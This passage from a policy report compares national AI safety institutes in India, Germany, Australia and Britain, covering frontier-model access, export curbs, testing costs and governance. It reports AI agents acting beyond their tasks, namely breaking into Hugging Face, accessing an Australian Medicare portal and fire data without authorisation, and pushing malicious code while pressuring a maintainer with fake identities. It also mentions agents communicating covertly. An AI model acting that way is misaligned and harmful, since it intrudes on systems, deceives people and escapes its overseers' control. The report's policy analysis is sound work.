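At the Seoul summit in May 2024, India joined a ministerial statement in support of AI safety institutes but didn't sign the separate statement of intent that led to the International Network. A month later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), two researchers at the think tank Carnegie India, argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that an Indian institute would give the government technical expertise and keep India involved in international talks. They expected companies to support the institute, since national testing capacity could help fend off burdensome regulation.

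Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, found opinion more divided that September. Supporters hoped an Indian institute would encourage other poorer countries and keep rich ones from setting global norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared another bureaucracy, and some asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri attributed much of the doubt to a belief that the existing institutes made rules. That belief was largely mistaken. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had pointed out that Britain's institute had no regulatory powers, although the EU's AI Office did.

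Chaudhuri still advised against copying Britain, the United States or Singapore, and suggested a centre at a leading technical university, with cheap computing power, where engineers from Kenya or Germany could work on AI for farming, water or health. Such a centre might do a lot of good, but India wouldn't learn from it whether a new model can break into a bank's computer systems.

The government then consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope, according to a 2024 written answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* described a chance for India to open the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and poor countries.

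### Thirteen projects and an unfinished institute

India chose a "hub and spoke" design for its safety institute. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme launched in March 2024, incubates the institute. Universities, companies and other partners join by taking on projects. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser said the research would use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. In its call for partners, IndiaAI described the aim as safety research "relevant to the developing world".

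The Mission chose eight projects in its first round. Their themes include reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms, according to NDTV. The institutions include the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Roorkee and a defence institute in Pune. A second call drew more than 400 proposals, of which the government accepted five, according to its Press Information Bureau (2025). Three of the five deal with deepfakes or forgery, judging by the descriptions in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*. A fourth looks for gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and the fifth develops tools for finding security holes in AI models.

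Officials have given different accounts of whether the institute exists yet. In November 2025, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote that the Mission had already "instituted" it. Eleven months later, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said there would be more projects after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Six days before that, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Most likely, India has a set of research grants and a plan, but no permanent organisation with its own testers.

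Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts the whole Mission's budget at ₹10,371 crore, a little over $1 billion. The institute appears to have no published budget or staff count. By August 2025 the Mission was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 processors at subsidised rates, so hardware is probably not the main obstacle.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same October event that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark. He was speaking as an insider, since his university has projects from both rounds. The joint tests in Hindi and Telugu came from the International Network, which doesn't list India as a member. India can download some of the Network's prompts and read its guidance, but Kenya, with a much smaller economy, has had more influence on what the Network tests.

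### The guidelines beside the frontier categories

In November 2025, the government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee that the IT ministry had set up. The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with existing regulators handling enforcement and companies taking voluntary measures. It saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

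The committee sorts the risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security. The table compares these with the frontier labs' usual concerns and with the themes of the thirteen projects.

| Risk | In the six categories | Funded projects on that theme |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | None |
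| Cyberattack | Under malicious use and national security | One, on security holes in AI models |
| Automated AI research | Not named | None |
| Loss of control | A category of its own | None |
| Manipulation and false content | Under malicious use and national security | Three, on deepfakes and forgery |
| Bias and discrimination | A category of its own | At least two |
| Interrupted supply of AI | Under systemic risks | None |

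Biological weapons are the clearest difference. The match on loss of control is closer than in Kenya's strategy, which doesn't mention that risk. The Indian committee warns that advanced systems might communicate through covert protocols and work together in ways that people can't control. Its safeguards include human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic cut-offs for systems that act too fast for people to step in, such as high-speed trading. These safeguards would help an Indian bank control its own trading program, but would do little about an agent that escapes from a test in California, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

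The committee also listed a systemic risk that the labs' frameworks leave out, the disruption of the AI supply chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. Seven months later, the US order cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

One of the committee's examples is specific to India, where the law bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus because some parents use them to abort girls. The committee points out that an AI model that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex, and it wants the government to review the law with such models in mind. In threat-model terms, the actor is a clinic or a family, the capability is ordinary image analysis, and the weakness is a law written before such software existed. No frontier test would cover this harm. It would also fail the suddenness condition that Ireri and colleagues proposed for African tests, because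 it builds up one pregnancy at a time.

The committee recommends using a national database of AI incidents and a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm" to decide which risks matter most. This approach should work well for deepfakes, which are common enough to count. It gives little guidance on harms that haven't happened yet, which include most of the labs' severe scenarios. Official summaries can narrow the list of risks further. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of AI risks.

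India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, part of the series that began with the safety summit at Bletchley Park. Investment was prominent, and *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports $200 billion in commitments. That month the Press Information Bureau restated the guidelines' principles, including human control and fairness, and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* tied safety to inclusion. Both texts emphasize trust and development rather than any particular frontier danger.

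### What changed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Later that month, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman led a high-level review of the threat, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. Sitharaman told banks to strengthen their defences and asked their association to develop a way to respond quickly together. The government also urged CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, and the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) to protect power grids, telecom networks and banking systems.

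The government was now using a threat model for cyberattack very close to the labs' own. The actor is anyone who obtains Mythos or an equally good model, the capability is finding flaws and combining them, and the weakness is the old software that many banks still run. On 26 April, CERT-In advised organisations to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw within hours rather than weeks, which would leave a payments server eight months out of date exposed to any critical flaw disclosed since its last update.

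Indian officials couldn't run Mythos Preview, so for evidence they had to rely on Anthropic's claims and the evaluation by Britain's AISI. No Indian company was in the first group of Project Glasswing. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, asked Anthropic to admit some, and the IT ministry began talks with Anthropic and the US government. In June, a small number of Indian organisations got access to the model through the programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, which doesn't name them. The US order followed on 12 June.

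### Testing with other models

Washington let Fable 5 return on 1 July, but a few days later *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still restricted to Glasswing's original participants. That apparently excluded the Indian organisations that had joined in June. Krishnan said the IT ministry was still asking for access but couldn't wait for it. The ministry had begun using other AI models to search critical code for flaws, and was encouraging departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

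CERT-In staff do this work in an isolated environment that officials call a "war room", using the models to examine code and repair the flaws they find. The news agency IANS, in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), quotes Krishnan as calling the work a "dry run" for the day Mythos arrives. The preparation is valuable in itself, because a list of flaws is useless until there are procedures for checking and repairing them.

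The protection the other models give is harder to judge. Gupta quotes Krishnan as saying they are "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), an account of remarks at the same conference, says existing models can carry out 60% to 70% of the testing. These are different claims, and it isn't clear how the ministry measured either.

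Suppose Mythos succeeds at every step of an attack and the substitute succeeds 65% of the time. If an attack needs only one flaw, the substitute completes 65 out of 100. If it needs four flaws in a row, the substitute completes about 18, because 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 is roughly 0.18. The war room could find most of the simple flaws and still miss the attacks that make Mythos unusual. Companies that tried Mythos said it found tens of thousands of flaws, compared with about 500 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, which also suggests that models can differ much more than a single percentage indicates.

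Although the testing is domestic, the war room may rely on closed American models, which Washington could restrict too. Indian companies are considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which would avoid that problem. Chaudhuri thinks using proprietary Chinese models for security work would be close to reckless, given India's disputed border with China, and notes that Indian strategists are wary even of the open ones.

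India is also funding its own models. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reports that the IndiaAI Mission led a $27 million investment in Soket AI, a Bengaluru start-up, in December. Soket released the weights of EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model that covers more than 100 languages and could be useful in a clinic or a tax office. But one training run at South Korea's compute threshold would cost about $140 million, more than five times the whole investment, so India is probably some way from having a domestic equivalent of Mythos.

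### What CERT-In's access allows

CERT-In had gained access to Mythos by early November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced the first version. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes IT ministry sources as saying the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment. This caution makes sense because anyone who saw the results of a search through government code would know where the government is weakest.

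With this access, India can use Mythos to test its own software. Testing Mythos itself, as AISI did, is a separate task. An Indian institute with AISI's kind of access could check before the model's release whether it refuses a criminal's request in Telugu as reliably as in English. CERT-In, whose job is to defend networks, handled more than 2.9 million cyber incidents in 2025, so it is unlikely to have much time to evaluate models.

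### A corridor to Washington or a task force at home

Two proposals from the spring of 2026 address India's lack of access. Chaudhuri, by then at the Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, wants a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States. The two governments would agree on the assurances India must give, and American companies could then legally share their best models with Indian users and officials. The United States would probably worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers.

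In this view, India needs special arrangements because it isn't a treaty ally. Britain, Japan and others would get access first and already have procedures for handling controlled technology, while India has struggled to get export waivers for jet engines and drones. Its main leverage is its market. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion there in eight months, and Chaudhuri warns that India could make business harder for American companies if they withhold their best models.

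Less than four weeks after the essay appeared, the US order cut off treaty allies as well. An agreement between governments would still be stronger than a contract with Anthropic only if it limited what the Commerce Department could do in an emergency. Negotiating one could also take years. India's nuclear agreement with the United States, which Chaudhuri cites as a precedent, took from 2005 to 2008. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in two months, so an agreement would have to cover a class of models rather than a named one.

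The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* also recommends bargaining for early access, but identifies a different source of leverage. Foreign companies run more than 2,100 technology and service centres in India, and some of these centres belong to members of Project Glasswing. A power failure in Bengaluru would hurt those companies, so they have a reason to press for Indian access. Their pressure might persuade Anthropic, but the June order showed that the US government can overrule the company.

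The brief's other recommendations depend less on Washington. A small task force would track AI models that could be used for attacks and write response plans for power companies, banks and telecom operators. It would work with whatever models it could get, much as the war room does now. NCIIPC would monitor critical systems continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. India would also seek agreements with the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU to share information about flaws that AI has found.

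The paper supports this with a causal diagram. In it, attackers with a Mythos-class model find more flaws and break into more Indian systems, and the proceeds help them find still more flaws. Faster repairs slow the cycle. The diagram has no numbers, so it can't show how much faster the repairs would have to be, but it covers the defender in more detail than most of the labs' frameworks do.

The brief helps to show that the task force would lack authority. It would make recommendations to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, whose office can coordinate other agencies but not give them orders. If a state electricity company ignored the response plan, neither the task force nor the coordinator could do much. The task force is still the better proposal to start with, because plans and faster repairs would be useful whether or not India keeps its access to Mythos. The corridor would matter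 more for flaws that only the best models can find.

### One frontier risk taken up in earnest

Before Mythos existed, India's guidelines already included the frontier labs' concerns about cyberattack and loss of control, and added local ones such as sex selection. India's research money, however, went mainly to deployment risks. After April 2026 the government acted on one of the labs' concerns, cyberattack, and gave the work to a cybersecurity agency rather than the safety institute.

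Loss of control has since begun to enter policy by the same route. When reporters asked in September about AI agents that had acted beyond their assigned tasks, IT ministry sources said these count as cyber incidents, which organisations must already report, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), the sources saw no reason for India to pause its own research because "we are not at the frontier end of it". That is a fair reason not to pause Indian research, but India is still exposed to risk from models developed elsewhere.

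Biological weapons have had no comparable moment. A government that waits for evidence of harm can learn from cyberattacks, because many are small and engineers can fix the flaws afterwards, but the first serious biological attack might already be a catastrophe. The preference for sectoral rules leaves another gap, because no sectoral regulator is responsible for checking a frontier model before Indians start using it. The ministry's sources want regulators to take the lead in their own fields, and the telecom regulator has proposed that operators report serious AI incidents.

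The government's view of regulation has changed since the guidelines. In October 2026, Vaishnaw said it was time to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). The paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Officials may be adding rules for frontier models, or they may be struggling to keep up with the technology.

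## Germany and Australia: new institutes in wealthy countries

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the German government had no access to it, although Germany could easily afford a safety institute as large as Britain's. Germany and Australia opened institutes between June and August. Both have the money and specialists to write their own threat models, but so far they have taken on mostly the same frontier dangers as Britain. Australia also plans to work on everyday harms.

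### How Mythos hastened Germany's decision

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. The decision came more than two years after Germany endorsed such institutes at the Seoul summit (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*).

Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the issue gained wider attention during a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with Anthropic, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

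Industry wanted an institute too. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the government lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do. KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), an entry in parliament's lobbying register, gives AI-assisted cyberattacks as the reason for founding one. OpenAI also supports the plan and offers its experience from abroad in *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), another register entry. The company may sincerely want competent testers, but it also has an interest in how they would treat its models.

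Four days after the council's decision, the US order cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Green members of parliament later cited the order in a motion on digital sovereignty, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*.

### What the German institute will do

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger modelled the German institute on the British one and wants it to test new systems such as Mythos quickly and advise the government. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) describes the institute's main task as pooling the government's capacity to analyse advanced models and their risks, work that BSI had done until then.

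Germany's AI safety institute opened in Berlin on 31 August as a "virtual" body built from two existing agencies. BSI handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute has no regulatory powers.

The government's reasons changed between June and August. Pralle and colleagues read the council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that by the launch, the digital ministry was also citing recent AI incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which probably explains much of the change. The institute also aims to support Germany's digital sovereignty,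 so it is meant to address dependence on foreign models as well as the labs' concerns.

Several German proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Germany would then have chosen a list very close to the British institute's.

Pralle and colleagues suggest two ways a German threat model could differ from existing ones. The institute could examine specialised models as well as general-purpose ones. A model trained on genetic sequences, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though it can't hold a conversation. Germany could also study its own exposure, because the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. The case for studying national exposure is probably stronger for a small member such as Malta, since a disaster in Germany would soon affect the rest of the market.

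### Money, pay and the limits of the mandate

The German government has not announced how much money or how many posts the institute will get. Bitkom asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, which would roughly match the funding of Britain's institute.

Even a large budget might not attract the right people, because German public-sector pay is low by the standards of AI companies. Pralle and colleagues therefore favour making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. Germany already has such a company, SPRIND, which funds high-risk inventions. By law, SPRIND can pay staff more than comparable federal employees when it has compelling reasons, and can carry 30% of its annual federal funding over into later years. The institute wouldn't get similar exemptions automatically by becoming a company, so parliament would have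 to grant them. In July the government said it couldn't yet give details of the institute's long-term legal form. The permanent site is also undecided, and Saarland still hopes to host the institute in its second phase.

The disagreement about scope matters more. Bitkom wants the institute to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also cover privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in jobs, health care and policing. Industry associations answer that other bodies already deal with labour law, consumer protection and data protection. This argument is stronger in Germany than it would be in Kenya, because a German rejected by a biased hiring system can turn to a data protection authority and a labour court. But the associations also represent companies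 that a broader institute might examine.

### What to do with a dangerous finding

The Federal Network Agency helps run the institute and also has a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany. A lab might therefore refuse to show the institute an unreleased model, fearing that the agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

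Wählisch has nearly the opposite worry, that researchers will find a serious danger and nobody will act. Wählisch thinks Germany should decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when to inform the public.

Suppose German testers found that an unreleased model would help the five bank robbers break into well-defended banks. If they kept the developer's name confidential, the Network Agency would know that the model existed but not which developer to contact. If they passed on the name, the next lab might decline to take part. One compromise would be to publish a short list of findings that end confidentiality, so that labs knew the terms before agreeing to a test, though some might still refuse.

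Wählisch concludes from an incident at Britain's AISI that Germany needs strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and independent review of serious incidents. Without such precautions, a country that begins testing frontier agents could create a danger it didn't have before. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to put malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself.

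Wählisch also recommends stable funding and freedom to publish, citing the Trump administration's changes to the American institute's name and mission in 2025. Kevin Baum, a co-author of the DFKI researchers' plan, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply building another centre, and wants a body that connects existing researchers, authorities and labs.

None of these measures guarantees access to models. Britain's institute has money and respected staff, but the White House's request to hold back new models still interrupted its early access for 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Until Germany builds its own capacity, it will also depend on what foreign institutes choose to share.

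### Australia's smaller institute

The Australian government announced its institute in late 2025. Australia already had some experience of testing from that year's joint cybersecurity exercise.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned to build the institute in stages, according to a document it released under freedom-of-information law. International work and parts of the teams that monitor "upstream risk" (roughly, model risk) and "downstream harm" (roughly, deployment risk) came first. The department expected in-house testing of frontier models, which was more complex, to be running by 30 April 2026. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* dates the start of operations to 2 June.

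The news agency AAP reports a budget of A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, roughly a sixteenth of Britain's. Money can't explain the whole difference between countries, because Singapore, with a much smaller population than Australia, spends about A$11 million a year. The Singapore figure is from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, which puts Australia's total at A$29.4 million.

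If a specialist cost A$250,000 a year with overheads, Australia's annual budget would pay for 30 people, with nothing left for computers. The government appears not to have published a staff count. It appointed Kate Conroy, who had led the air force's work on AI, as general manager for AI governance, and planned to recruit other staff under ordinary public-service procedures, which Germany's advisers are trying to avoid. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, proposes raising the budget to as much as A$100 million a year, which would bring it close to Britain's.

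The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed technical assessments, international cooperation and published research among the institute's functions. These match how Britain's AISI works, most closely in the plan to test frontier models. Australia goes beyond the British agenda by planning to address immediate harms, particularly to marginalised people, and by helping domestic regulators respond to AI. In techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, a union representative welcomed the government's commitment that the institute could help hold developers, often based overseas, accountable to Australian law.

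Australia therefore wants one institute to cover both kinds of risk, for less than a tenth of what Britain spends. On that budget, it may not study either kind in depth. Sharing the frontier tests with other Network members would leave more money for research on local harms, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do for Australia.

### The OpenAI agent in Australian systems

On 18 June 2026, sixteen days after the Australian institute opened, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a government website. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agency Services Australia runs the portal and that the agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI evaluation.

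Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken unintended actions. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes both accounts. Albanese said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files and written files to an internal server.

The known damage is small. Albanese said investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) refers to "health care records", but OpenAI describes the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

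On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another case, in which a model had obtained fire statistics that a New South Wales state agency hadn't made public (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

| | Medicare statistics portal | Fire History service |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Services Australia | NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service |
| Date of access | 18 June | Probably June |
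| Who reported finding it | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI, during the same wider review |
| Date OpenAI told officials | 10 September | 1 October |
| Non-public material | Health statistics and file names | Summary fire statistics |
| Government inquiry | Federal forensic investigation | Several state agencies |

The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the federal government also began checking whether OpenAI's agent had breached other systems. Neither OpenAI nor the prime minister suggested that Australian officials had noticed the access to the Medicare portal before the company told them.

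Australia relied on OpenAI's account of what the agent was doing in the evaluation and what information it accessed. The company's public statements and the prime minister's remarks don't establish whether it also handed over the agent's logs or let Australian investigators examine the model. Services Australia's own records might show which files the agent opened, but an investigator would need OpenAI's records to learn what instructions the agent had and whether anyone was watching. OpenAI apologised and offered to help Australia develop ways of disclosing and responding to such incidents, but that offer doesn't give Australia a right to the evidence.

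### Whether loss of control is a distant concern

The Australian case meets only part of OpenAI's definition of loss of control. The agent did things its developer hadn't intended, but nobody has reported that it resisted being changed or switched off. Someone who reserves the term for catastrophes could reasonably say that none has happened, and a few leaked statistics are weak evidence that one is close.

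The case is much stronger evidence against the idea that a country is safe because it builds no frontier models. Australia hadn't bought this model or connected it to a hospital. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, and Australia's only involvement was having a website that people could reach from abroad. Kenya and India also have many such websites. The agent came from inside a major AI company, where Anthropic expects the worst near-term danger, but it affected a system in another country.

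More money for the Australian institute probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. Even guaranteed access to models before release might have come too late, because a lab can run its own evaluations long before it invites outside testers. The government could have protected the portal better, and it could press labs to report such incidents sooner.

Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government. The notification came 84 days after the incident. OpenAI found the activity in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by one to five weeks, but most of it would have remained. To shorten the rest, OpenAI would have to watch its agents more closely during tests, or Services Australia would have to spot the intruder itself.

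## What independent testing requires

Australian investigators relied on OpenAI for much of what they learned about the agent in the Medicare portal. Britain spends far more on testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. An AISI job advertisement from August 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in the world. But AISI still depends on the labs' cooperation because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

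To test models independently, a country needs specialists, computers, a secure place to work, access to the models, and test material that fits local conditions. It also needs someone with a duty to act on the results. Few small countries can afford all of this, but some of the tests they need most are fairly cheap.

### AISI and its smaller counterparts

| Country | Annual budget | In pounds | Known resources |
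|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing |
| Singapore | A$11 million | About £6 million | Its own testing software, Moonshot |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | About £4 million | No published staff count |
| Germany | Not announced | Unknown | Two existing agencies |

The budgets understate Britain's advantage because they leave out most of the computing power. AISI has priority access to machines worth more than twenty years of its budget, although other researchers use them too.

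AISI pays less than private companies but has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff by taking on too many tasks. An institute with three testers has to be much more selective about the tasks it takes on.

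### Access by invitation

Anyone who pays for a released model can test it, as long as the company doesn't block the questions. AISI can also test some models before release, so developers can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, these early tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

AISI's early access depends on continuing negotiation. When the White House asked the labs in September to hold back new models, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked for weeks with the labs and American officials to keep AISI's access. Venues for the talks included the King's gathering of AI developers in Scotland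 and the UN General Assembly. By then, AISI was testing a new generation of models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers from small countries rarely get such meetings, so their countries shouldn't build a testing programme around access before release.

A law could make access less dependent on goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a legal right to examine models. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention that guaranteed every signatory access to test results could help countries that have no influence over the labs.

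The British government has proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith is a critic of the amendment and may be reading it too broadly. Narayan had described more modest aims, such as reporting near misses and learning from incidents. The committee still listed access as a gap in November.

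Smith also worries that regulation delays new models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no legal right to examine models, so such a right can't explain its delays, though other rules may. A small country has more reason to worry, because a lab would lose little by staying out of its market.

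A government could instead put its demands in purchase contracts. A health ministry buying an AI assistant for its clinics could require the seller to allow testing, announce any change of model and hand over records after an accident. The contract would bind the seller, though probably not the lab that trained the underlying model. It also couldn't override an order like the American one in June.

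### Specialists, security and local data

Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes biologists as well as AI engineers. Testing an AI assistant for clinics takes one or two engineers, plus nurses and translators who know how patients describe their symptoms. A small country already has these nurses and translators, while AISI would struggle to find them in London.

The security a test needs also varies. A test of whether an agent can break into a server should use a copy of the server on an isolated network, while a person watches and can stop the agent. AISI's July incident happened without these precautions. Testers also have to protect any list of the flaws they find in real systems. A clinic test with invented patients needs much less protection, though evaluators should still keep the cases private.

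Getting local data can be the slowest part of testing. Ireri and colleagues point out that datasets on health or infrastructure may not exist in many African countries, and that collecting them can take so long that the test results arrive after a ministry has started using the system. They recommend balancing realism against speed and cost. To test a clinic assistant, a ministry could begin with cases that experienced nurses remember and replace them later with anonymised records.

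### Somebody who has to act

AISI isn't a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee also says the government has no power to halt deployment, so a model could still go on sale after AISI found a serious danger in it.

A health ministry has more control over its own clinics. It can refuse to buy an assistant that gives dangerous advice, and it needs no new law to do so. It should decide before the test how many dangerous answers it will tolerate and which official must stop the purchase if the assistant exceeds that number. If it waits until the results arrive, with 1,000 clinics due to open, officials will be tempted to explain the failures away.

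The British government has shown that it is easier to act on findings about one's own systems. Narayan reports that two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 government departments. Those departments could repair their own software, but they couldn't have repaired a flaw in Google's model.

### What one test would cost

Ireri and colleagues put the price of the best commercial models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million output tokens, and estimate that a project needing 50 million output tokens could cost $6,000 a month. But 50 million tokens at $10 per million cost $500, and $6,000 would be the right figure for a year at 50 million tokens a month.

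For example, the clinic assistant test outlined earlier has 200 patient cases in three versions each, or 600 questions. Evaluators give these to three models in English, in Swahili and in a mixture of the two, and run the full set five times, which produces 27,000 answers. If each answer takes 2,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, the total is 54 million tokens, close to the figure that Ireri and colleagues use.

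The budget below uses their prices for output tokens and hardware. The other rates are assumptions: $2 per million input tokens, $20 an hour for nurses and translators, and $5,000 a month for an engineer.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the models | 54 million output tokens | $540 |
| Questions and treatment guidelines | 108 million input tokens | $216 |
| Judge model to grade the answers | 162 million input tokens and 8.1 million output tokens | $405 |
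| Writing and checking the cases | 400 hours | $8,000 |
| Translation | 400 hours | $8,000 |
| Human grading | 585 hours | $11,700 |
| Engineer | Three months | $15,000 |
| Computer for a mid-size open-weight model | Top of the paper's price range | $9,000 |
| Total | | About $53,000 |

Human grading is included because judge models make mistakes, especially in some languages. Two nurses each grade 325 answers per model in each language, spending six minutes on each answer. That is enough to estimate the judge's error rate to within about five percentage points. For simplicity, the table uses commercial prices for all three models, although one would run on the institute's own computer.

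Model fees are about 2% of the total, and would still be only about a tenth if they were five times higher. Ireri and colleagues describe the expense of testing as a "safety tax" on African institutions, which is fair for the whole budget, but most of the money pays for people's time. Repeating the test on new models would cost about $18,000, because the institute would already have the cases, translations and computer, and would need the engineer for perhaps one month instead of three.

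Tests of agents can cost much more to run. At each step, an agent may reread everything it has done so far, so one attempt at a hacking task might use five million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, which would cost $12 at the same prices. Forty tasks, each attempted ten times, would cost $4,800 per model.

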